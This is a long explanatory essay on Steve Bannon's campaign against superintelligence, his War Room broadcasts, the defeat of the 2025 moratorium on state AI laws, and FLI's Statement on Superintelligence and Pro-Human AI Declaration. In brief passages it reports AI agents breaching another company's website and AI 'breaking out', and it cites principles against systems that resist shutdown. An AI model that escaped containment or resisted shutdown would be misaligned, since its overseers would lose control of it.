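# Steve Bannon's campaign against superintelligence

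## From opposing transhumanism to warning about AI

Steve Bannon, an American political strategist and broadcaster, is one of the best-known opponents of superintelligence on the American right. Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bannon joined Donald Trump's presidential campaign late in the 2016 race and served briefly as White House chief strategist. In 2021 he was attacking transhumanism on religious grounds, and he now repeats much of that criticism when he talks about AI. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

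Bannon's platform is War Room, a political webcast and podcast that he has hosted since 2019. Inskeep (2025) reported in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* that he produces 22 hours of it a week, four each weekday and two on Saturday. Billot (2025), who interviewed him for the British site UnHerd, put the audience at hundreds of thousands, while the ADL, a civil rights group that tracks extremism, writes of millions of listeners a day. Neither explains how it reached its figure. Who listens may matter more than how many do. In an interview of 3 October 2025, which Becker published as *Steve Bannon*, Bannon described the show as a source of "actionable information" for activists in Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. He told Inskeep that Trump watches it too.

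Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can; superintelligence would be far more capable. Bannon also talks of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and progress escapes human control, an idea that Salon traces to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge. Transhumanists want to change human beings, whereas a company building AGI is making something separate that might never alter a human body. Someone could oppose either one and accept the other, so Bannon's move from opposing transhumanism to opposing AGI needs explaining.

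### The broadcasts of February 2021

By February 2021, Bannon was already discussing transhumanism at length on his programme, then called *War Room: Pandemic*. *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, published by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group unsympathetic to him, includes clips from that month. Bannon drew on *Homo Deus*, a bestseller in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari considers whether humans might one day escape sickness and death. Bannon called it "absolutely brilliant" and told everyone to get a copy. Harari had been careful not to predict that any of this would happen, but Bannon told his audience that the experiments were already going on.

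On 26 February he said that a "technocratic elite" of atheist materialists wanted eternal life, that transhumanism was their religion, and that it would end, like communism, as "the God that failed" (the title of a 1949 book of essays by former communists). He added that Trump's own supporters were paying for the research without knowing it.

Other episodes that month made wilder claims. On 18 February Andrew Torba, the chief executive of the far-right social network Gab, said on the show that Silicon Valley wanted to put chips in people's brains and wrists, which would turn ordinary people into "digital serfs". Two days later he and Bannon urged listeners to leave mainstream institutions and build a Christian economy. On 24 February Bannon promised to show how transhumanism connected with the theory that laboratory experiments in Wuhan had produced the coronavirus. Media Matters read all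 this as an extension of his anti-vaccine rhetoric, which is fair but incomplete. None of the clips discuss machines that might become smarter than the people who made them, but Bannon spoke again of serfs and the elite that wants to live for ever in his speeches about AI four years later.

### Joe Allen and *Dark Aeon*

Bannon gave War Room a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who held the post by the time his book *Dark Aeon* came out in 2023. Allen had toured the world as an arena rigger for concerts and cage fights. He also held a master's degree from Boston University, where, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, he studied cognitive science and human evolution as they pertain to religion. His work already included AI when the book was new, and Radio America's *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism*, an interview from that time, covers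 the harm he expects from its rapid rise.

Allen begins his argument by defining transhumanism, in Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, as a drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". The usual definition lists particular limits, such as ageing, that technology might remove. Under Allen's definition, people leave the human condition itself behind, so he can object to the aim without first showing that any given device is unsafe.

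He then argues that the drive is religious. Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* summarises a War Room piece in which he used Elon Musk and the musician Grimes as examples. He argued that a new spiritual order underlies their dreams of technocracy, one in which humans must finally submit to machines.

Allen links the altered human to the superhuman machine most clearly in his attacks on Musk's businesses. Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!* describes two broadcasts in which he portrayed Musk as a Trojan Tesla with an army of robots hiding inside. The magazine lists among Musk's plans a godlike AI that will threaten humanity and a brain implant that will protect people from it. Anyone who accepts that such an AI is coming has a reason to accept the implant. On this view, the AI race will push reluctant people into becoming transhumanists, so even someone who cares only about the danger of transhumanism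 has to care about AI.

Allen also thinks much of the damage comes before any superintelligence does. In an April 2025 conversation with the artist Jonathan Pageau, which Pageau (2025) published as *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, they discussed AI warfare, the Stargate data-centre project and what happens when tools stop serving people and start to define them.

The argument is weak where it infers what AI will do from the motives of the people who fund it. Some rich men who fund AI do hope to live forever, but an AI built by people with no interest in immortality would be no easier to control. Allen's case about dependence and coercion doesn't rely on the theology, though he seldom separates the two.

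By 2026 Allen was bringing War Room more of the material that AI-risk researchers discuss. According to the listing for the 11 March episode, which was mostly about the war with Iran, he discussed how AI compresses the time for military decisions, forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and a "human-first" political movement. On 8 April, in *Episode 5284*, he told viewers that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had created "a non-human mind that excels at hacking". Bannon added that it had taught itself the skill and was still improving. Allen had left his post by September, when Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reported that he told a conservative audience that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" which had already broken out and invaded other companies. He was probably alluding to an incident that July, in which AI agents from OpenAI breached the website of another firm,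 Hugging Face. The metaphor presents a technical worry about containment as a border issue, which his audience already felt strongly about.

### Musk, the "broligarchs" and the four horsemen

Bannon turned his attention to AI during a fight about immigration. In December 2024 Musk, then one of Trump's most important backers, promised to "go to war" for H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreign workers. Bannon wanted to abolish the programme. Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* reproduces a Breitbart report of 11 January 2025 in which Bannon accused Musk of being self-serving. A week later he told Inskeep that the Silicon Valley oligarchs did not believe in self-government and wanted "techno-feudalism". By the end of the month he was calling them "broligarchs", a name that appears in the title of New York Times Opinion's *Steve Bannon on 'Broligarchs' vs. Populism*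 (2025).

Bannon was inconsistent about how much these men mattered. In January he said Musk had "very little power", and praised him for helping in the election and planning to cut the federal government. In February he told Billot that Musk was "the one with power at the moment", called him a parasitic illegal immigrant (Musk is a naturalised citizen) and accused him of playing God.

In that February interview, Bannon also made AI one of three issues on which he would not give way, alongside China and visas. Billot understood him to rank the AI threat above China, even though Bannon calls himself a "super hawk" on Beijing. Vice President J.D. Vance had just promised AI growth that would favour workers. Bannon did not believe it, and said the wealthiest people in the country had taken "the commanding heights of the algorithmic age with no controls".

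By June 2025, Bannon was calling Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI horsemen of the apocalypse, in a War Room episode quoted by Salon. He said they were bringing on the most radical transformation in human history for eternal life, money and power, and that "it must be stopped."

Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, as figures from the Book of Revelation. But he said Bannon means another of his phrases, that transhumanism is a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, "in a much more literal sense than I would take it myself". In the Gospels, Jesus calls this sin unforgivable. If Allen is right, Bannon uses the horsemen to warn that a few men are dangerous, a problem that better men or better rules could address, but no safety standard would meet his objection that transhumanism is blasphemy.

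Allen keeps some distance from the fringe. He told Salon that the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones takes the singularity "entirely too seriously", while plenty of ordinary conservatives neither know nor care about the technology. He said many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims fall between the two and feel "enormous apprehension". This middle group is the natural audience for Bannon's case.

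### What Bannon objects to, and what would satisfy him

Bannon runs his complaints together, often in one breath. They call for different policies, and some of the policies get in each other's way.

Bannon's oldest objection is religious. In the October 2025 interview with Becker, he said that all the technology leaders he had talked to in person were focused on eternal life, and that people formed by the "Judeo-Christian West" see this as "an exact mockery of God". He also gave a version that an atheist could accept. If parents can pay to enhance their children, and the enhanced children get into Harvard, families who refuse because they want to remain in God's image will fall behind, and their freedom to refuse will be worth less each year. Regulating the quality or safety of enhancements would not help them. This objection supports a ban on human enhancement at least, and also on AGI if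 one thinks, as Bannon does, that AGI would help bring about such enhancement.

His complaint about jobs requires a weaker remedy. He told Billot that AI would take entry-level technical and administrative work as well as blue-collar work. To Becker he described an "AI jobs apocalypse" in which science and engineering graduates were already unemployed while companies kept importing labour and wanted to use AI with no constraints. A government could partly address this by limiting visas and the replacement of staff, without restricting what the laboratories build.

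Bannon is most specific about wealth and power, and on these subjects he sounds like part of the American left. He calls his movement "neo-Brandeisian", after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who fought monopolies, and he wants the technology giants broken up. When Becker asked what that would do to the retirement savings of a voter in Michigan, Bannon replied that many smaller companies would be worth more in total, and that much of the rise in AI shares was fantasy, a bubble as bad as the dot-com boom. In a broadcast on 6 November 2025, excerpted in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"*, he complained that the country had bet its economy on people he considered incompetent outside a narrow technical field.

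AI can be both a bubble and the greatest transformation in history, just as the dot-com crash ruined investors while the internet carried on. The proposed remedy is harder to defend. Breaking up three or four companies could leave ten competitors, which would spread the wealth but increase the risk that a developer loses control of its system.

Bannon also objects that the laboratories work out of public view and answer to nobody. He told Becker that three or four companies were driving AI "with no guardrails at all" and that neither Wall Street nor corporate America wanted any oversight. Disclosure rules and outside inspection would be the obvious response. They are also the mildest measures his arguments support, since a company could publish its tests, admit the inspectors and keep building.

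Loss of control is the complaint Bannon shares with AI safety researchers. *Excerpts on AI* includes his most careful statement of it, from closing remarks at NatCon, a conference of nationalist conservatives. He granted that AI might bring "tremendous upsides" but called it a "bottomless pit", with a downside that nobody understands or can put into words. He is arguing for precaution. Since neither he nor the people building a superintelligence know how it would cause a disaster, he thinks the builders should not be allowed to go ahead on their own authority. This argument supports a halt until somebody can show that control is possible, which is close to what he signed in October 2025. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he wanted Trump to use executive power because legislation would take too long.

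Competition with China complicates all of these remedies except perhaps the visas. AI companies say that if America slows down, Beijing will win, and Bannon himself lists AI among the industries that China set out to dominate. He replied to Becker that the same companies already had monopolies in social media and that TikTok outplayed them. This is a decent reason to distrust the companies, but it leaves open what to do if America stops and China carries on.

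### An older view, with one addition

In the Becker interview, Bannon treats AI as one of five technologies, along with robotics, quantum computing, advanced chips and biotechnology, that together lead to the singularity and to a "Homo sapiens 2.0". This is the same worry he had in 2021, with more technical detail. He does not say that a book, a scientist or a new model changed his mind. When he gives grounds for alarm, he tends to cite what the people building the technology tell him about eternal life when he meets them, or their public talk of a "Big Bang" for AI.

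Salon suggested that Bannon's attacks on AI might be just another part of his struggle with Musk for influence over Trump. The timing fits, since the attacks grew louder as the two men's quarrel over visas did. The feud probably explains why the attacks intensified, but it cannot explain their content. Bannon was already accusing a technological elite of seeking eternal life in 2021, and in 2025 he made the same charge against Amodei and Altman, who had no part in the visa fight. However, Media Matters picked its 2021 clips to illustrate transhumanism, so they cannot prove that he was ignoring AI at the time.

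By February 2021, Bannon was already attacking the elite, its false religion and its desire for immortality, and a guest had added the idea of serfs. He brought in visas and "techno-feudalism" in January 2025, the threat to jobs and a demand for controls on AI a month later, and an explicit warning about AGI by that October. Most of this applies the old argument to new targets. In the 2021 broadcasts, he warned that the technocrats would get what they wanted. He still believes that, but he now also warns that they may build something they cannot control, in which case their own plans would fail along with everyone else's.

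## How War Room helped defeat a ban on state AI laws

In June 2025, Republicans in Congress came close to stopping US states from enforcing their own AI laws. The day before the vote, Bannon turned War Room against the plan, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. He credits his audience with the victory. Several of his allies in the fight and some of the plan's supporters agree, but the plan already had powerful opponents.

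### What the moratorium would have done

Federal preemption is the use of national law to override or block state law. Congress usually replaces state rules with a national one, as it did with food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws for ten years with no federal law to replace them. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Congress had "never really done" that before. The moratorium would have applied to state laws, not to AI development, which its supporters hoped to speed up.

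The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the measure would probably have overridden. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100. The laws covered subjects such as sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. New York's legislature had also just passed the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to test them for safety.

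Republicans put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, because the Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes. Everything in a budget bill has to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, attached the ban to broadband grants. A state that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws, and taking the money would also put at risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion. According to Obsolete, Montana's share of the $42.5 billion equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, and New York's equalled 0.3 per cent. The condition would have put the most pressure on rural Republican states that regulate little, although the ban's supporters complained mostly about California and New York.

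The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all asked the Trump administration to override state laws in some form, and an industry lobbyist told Obsolete that this version really came from Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks, the White House AI "czar", supported it. Amodei, one of Bannon's horsemen, agreed with Bannon in opposing it and called it "far too blunt an instrument".

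### The last day

War Room had carried attacks on the measure for at least a week. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed on the show on 24 June to remove the measure from the bill. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the conservative Article III Project, had also appeared on the show. In an interview that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) quotes, he warned that AI companies could "just ignore" laws in Florida and Texas against censoring conservatives.

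Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's leading Republican critic in the Senate, wrote to the majority leader that week asking him to drop it. Over the weekend she instead made a deal with Cruz for a five-year ban that would exempt certain state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. With her support, the ban seemed to have enough votes to pass.

Nguyen gives the fullest account of what happened next in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published by The Verge that July. At eight on the morning of Monday 30 June, Davis rang Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of the show. Bannon had thought the matter settled, but Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original", and Bannon gave him the hour.

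Davis was exaggerating, since the deal halved the length of the ban, but the exceptions were weaker than they looked because they covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a collection of responses titled *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* that, because of this condition, the ban would still apply to many child-safety laws. It would even apply to the ELVIS Act, a law from Blackburn's own state that protects musicians' voices from imitation.

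On air, Davis told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Bannon's audience had spent years opposing amnesty for illegal immigrants, so the word needed no explanation. The word also turned a dull question about which level of government should write the rules into one about whether rich men should get away with something.

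When Davis went off air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he promised her as many calls and messages from his audience as she needed, and told her "don't think you have to compromise". At about six that evening he announced on the show that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she hadn't. She confirmed at eight that she had. At nine she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, later signed on.

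Cruz was still confident. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that few Republicans would be "eager to defy President Trump", who had reportedly approved the compromise. It was rumoured that Trump would endorse the moratorium at one in the morning. Davis was urging the White House to stay out of it, and says he texted Trump directly. Trump stayed silent. Cruz voted for Blackburn's amendment, which struck out his own provision. The log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025) shows that voting began at 4:09 a.m. on 1 July and that the Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

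### How much of it was Bannon's doing

Republican staff and conservative lobbyists who were tracking the votes told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek, who handles government affairs for FLI, said that it "basically went down the way" the two men described it on the show. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also reports that the compromise floundered after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. Blackburn's spokeswoman disputes that he persuaded her. All of these people had an interest in how the reversal was explained. FLI was lobbying against the moratorium, and few senators would want to look as though a broadcaster had pushed them.

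Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats were already against the moratorium by 27 June, and Nguyen treats them all as opposed by the final night. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the opposition to 49, and Blackburn brought it to 50. Opponents still needed one more vote because amendments fail on a tie, as three others did that morning, and Collins supplied it. Bannon can therefore claim credit for at most one of the two deciding votes, Blackburn's, and she had asked for the same thing four days earlier. Nguyen does not connect Collins's decision with War Room.

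Blackburn had other reasons to abandon the compromise. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, strongly opposed it and complained that the senators had written it without consulting the group. The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Heritage Foundation, the most influential conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium, as did parents whose children had died after harm online. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping and worried about the broadband grants. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Arkansas governor who led the Republican governors' letter, gave the credit to Blackburn, according to PBS.

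Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. If all of those contacts went to Republicans, each office received about 170 on average, enough for staff to notice in a day. But these are his own figures, and 3,000 people are a small part of an audience in the hundreds of thousands.

Trump's silence may have mattered more than the calls, since an endorsement could have brought wavering Republicans back. Davis had asked for that silence, but Trump also had his own reason to keep quiet. He wanted the bill by 4 July, the House had passed its first version by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of his loudest supporters in the chamber, had said she would vote no if the moratorium stayed in.

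Most likely, the governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups had made the moratorium unpopular enough to lose, and Bannon and Davis helped break the compromise that might have saved it. Blackburn might have backed out without them, but perhaps not in time.

The 99–1 vote is almost no help in judging War Room's influence, because a campaign that persuaded one senator could have produced the same result as one that persuaded fifty. Nguyen treats the 52 Republican votes against the moratorium as a display of MAGA's political capital, but Cruz cast one of them, and he had not changed his mind. Once the amendment had a majority and Trump had said nothing, a Republican gained little by defending an unpopular clause that was about to disappear. Striking it also helped the rest of the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservatives had been uncomfortable voting for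 a package that contained it.

### The case for a single national rule

The moratorium's defeat in 2025 did not refute the argument for preemption, which is better than the moratorium itself was. A company usually sells the same AI model in every state and cannot easily build another for California, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including Texans, who cannot vote there. Start-ups may also be unable to pay the lawyers needed to follow fifty sets of rules, as large companies can, which is why Americans for Prosperity, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, said a patchwork would "crush startups". If compliance slows American developers, China gains. Ryan Fournier of Students for Trump, quoted by the Associated Press, wrote that the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China.

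A reporter for Obsolete asked supporters of the ban for examples of state AI laws that contradict each other. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but he had no example of a real contradiction. This shows that a company could obey all the laws at once, usually by following the strictest, but it leaves open whether doing so is cheap and whether Texans should accept Californian rules.

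The populists had a better answer: Congress had no law to replace the states' laws. On the Senate floor, Blackburn said Congress had failed to protect children and copyright, while the states had passed laws to do so. Even Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who championed the moratorium in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". This is a good objection to a ten-year gap in the law, but a much weaker one to a federal statute as strong as the state laws it replaces.

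Bannon wants to counter Chinese competition by restricting China rather than state AI laws. In *Episode 5233* (2026) of War Room, he cited a new case of illegal shipments to China involving more than $2 billion of advanced Nvidia chips. He said that if America cut off chips, training and access to its universities, China "would not even be close to being competitive". He may be right that export controls would protect the American lead better than a ban on state laws would. But he did not address whether state laws also slow American companies down, and a government could both control exports and ban state laws.

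### Later attempts, from the defence bill to 2026

Preemption returned within five months. In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state laws into the annual defence bill. Bannon attacked the plan on War Room. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* (2025) quotes him complaining that its backers wanted to slip it through "in the dark of night". Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it an insult to voters. Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged his party in a letter from his office (2025) to vote against the whole defence bill if it included the ban. Neenan (2025) reported that by early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was looking for somewhere else to put the ban.

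Bannon later told his audience that they had stopped preemption twice. His claim to the second victory is weaker, because he was one of many opponents and there is no record of his influence like the one from 30 June, which includes a phone call and a named senator.

Bannon failed to stop the next attempt, an executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed on 11 December. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that populists had offered the White House two alternative drafts that week but had failed to shape the result. Bannon blamed Sacks, who he said had "face-planted twice" in Congress and now "completely misleads the President". The order could not repeal state laws, since a president has no power to do so. It directed the attorney general to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money and asked for a bill that Congress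 could pass. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that the final text, issued after objections from Republicans in Congress and others, limited that request in ways a leaked draft had not.

The White House published its proposals for the bill on 20 March 2026. On that day's show, Bannon said they left "a lot to be desired" on child safety and had a reporter from the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, explain the basics of preemption to viewers. He looked to Blackburn to lead the resistance. But she had just put forward her own plan, which, according to Tech Policy Press, also included preemption. It would let Washington override the states in return for protections for what Davis calls the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

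By then, Bannon was asking for more federal power himself. In May he signed a letter to Trump that called for mandatory testing and government approval of the most dangerous models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view in the White House still favored light regulation and blocking most state AI laws. Bannon's support for strong federal controls is consistent with his defense of state laws if the federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further.

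Much of the argument in Congress has since been about that condition. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the May letter with Bannon, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the override. Bullock (2026) similarly concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. In September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would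 also override state AI laws. The blocking power was very close to Bannon's main demand, but he had twice campaigned against overriding state laws.

Bannon is less visible in these negotiations than he was in 2025, and by September he was pressing Trump to act without waiting for Congress. The administration has had some success without Congress. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

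At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption law. The leading House bill, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her version has a better chance once Democrats take control of the House in January, but someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

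## The superintelligence statement and the joint campaigns that followed

On 22 October 2025, less than four months after the Senate threw out the ban on state AI laws, Bannon signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which went much further than letting the states regulate. The statement, a single sentence of 30 words, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the idea also had "strong public buy-in".

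### What the Statement would prohibit, and until when

Both conditions must hold before anyone may lift the ban. To meet the first, scientists would need confidence in the developers and whoever inspects them, as well as in the technique, because a company might know of a safe method and skip it to save time. The second lets the public veto even a superintelligence that every expert considers safe. The Statement does not specify who judges whether there is a consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or whether "the public" means Americans or people worldwide.

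The sentence sets two conditions for ending the ban but does not require the ban to end once both are met. Someone who thinks building a superintelligence is blasphemous can therefore sign without promising to accept one later, and a researcher who hopes to build one in twenty years can sign too.

The Future of Life Institute is less precise about what it wants to prohibit. The introduction to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that would beat all humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks", but the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most" of them. (The press release's web page is now dated 27 March 2026, five months after the launch.) A system that outdid everyone at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis but could not run a business might be illegal under the press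 release's definition but not under the statement's.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said in the same release that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition but omits the second, which is unrelated to safety.

FLI's earlier open letter, published in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of state-of-the-art systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Musk signed while he was quietly founding his own AI company. No major developer paused. Unlike the letter, the Statement has no end date and would leave companies free to build anything short of superintelligence.

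Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, no longer expected the companies to restrain themselves. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reported that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. He wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the government stepped in.

The narrower ban is harder to apply because a company knows when it is training a more powerful model than its last one, but may not know beforehand whether the result will be superintelligent. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took the Statement to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On that reading, a regulator would have to estimate this chance for each new model, and the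 laboratories and their critics disagree about it. He thought the Statement could be useful without proposing a particular policy, because it would show people how many others shared their objection.

### The signatories and the poll

The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. They were joined by two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed too.

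Yuval Noah Harari also signed, and warned that superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization". In 2021 Bannon had used Harari's *Homo Deus* to warn his audience about what the technological elite was planning. A Future of Life Institute newsletter also lists Grimes as a signatory. Joe Allen had once cited her and Musk as examples of the new machine religion.

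Hundreds of people had signed at the launch. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000, and FLI's newsletter then reported almost 65,000. Growth slowed after that, and by July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as signed the 2023 letter, though signing an open web form takes very little effort.

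FLI published a poll alongside the Statement to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm commissioned by FLI, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read an explanation of "superhuman AI", which is included in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). They read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and that many researchers thought AI might go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. The explanation is fairly balanced, but many respondents were probably meeting the idea for the first time, so their answers partly reflect their reactions to a few paragraphs of description.

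According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 34 per cent held the first view, which is similar to the Statement's position, and 30 per cent held the second, which is stricter. In a separate question, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12 per cent opposed it.

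Tegmark summed up the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he reached by subtracting the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette counted 16 per cent as "bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that includes both that 5 per cent and people content to leave it to normal business processes. Another 16 per cent were ambivalent. Even without Tegmark's figure, the poll shows majority support for caution.

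Bannon's own argument found less support. When Bryson Gillette listed possible benefits of superhuman AI, 58 per cent of respondents called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop it. The question combines curing illness with living for ever, so it can't show how many people want immortality. Still, most respondents were not repelled by the ambition that Bannon calls a mockery of God, and many of them must have favoured restrictions for reasons other than his.

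### Why Bannon was on the list

CBS News described the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's movement while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. One reason for the attempt may be that Republicans made up 47 per cent of the minority in the poll who were happy for companies to go ahead with superhuman AI. FLI and War Room had also just spent the summer on the same side of the fight over state laws, so Bannon was an obvious person to ask.

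Bannon gave the press no explanation that day. Dastin noted in the Reuters report *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that neither Bannon nor Beck had immediately responded to a request for comment. In his interview with Becker three weeks earlier, Bannon had complained about eternal life, lost jobs and the absence of guardrails, the last of which is closest to the Statement.

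### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI next tried to get the same unlikely mix of people to agree on more than one sentence. In January 2026, about 90 of them met at a Marriott in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. Tegmark had sent the invitations, and had also invited Allen to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. The attendee list is private. Nguyen's account places Allen at the New Orleans meeting but does not place Bannon there.

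FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, said that corporate interests tended to take over such meetings through their size and money. Excluding the industry was a change for FLI, whose 2017 AI principles were supported by Musk and Altman, among others. The exclusion probably made agreement easier, since the people who would have to obey the rules might have raised more objections. Nguyen reports that 94 per cent of those attending approved even the least popular proposal.

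FLI released the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March. It contains 33 principles, which the coalition drafted in several workshops and then ratified in New Orleans (Hardin 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). Bannon endorsed it, as did Rice, Bengio, Beck and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The organisations that endorsed it included the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. FLI has since listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations as endorsers. Among the individuals is an AI industry executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division.

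The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the conditional prohibition, except that scientists must agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the Statement has "will be done". The new condition is easier to satisfy, because a safe method would be enough even if nobody trusted the companies to use it. There is no sign that the change was deliberate.

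Other principles would restrict AI well before it became superintelligent. Developers could not build systems that improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Highly autonomous systems would need outside review before development unless it was obvious that people could control them. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. Much of the rest would fit on War Room, including the rejection of AI monopolies and government bailouts, and a preamble that attacks an "influential fringe" for wanting to alter or replace humanity.

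Endorsers agree only with "the spirit" of these principles, so Bannon's endorsement does not show that he supports all 33 points. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, used this latitude to publish its own statement, in which it warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable and asked for stronger bargaining rights.

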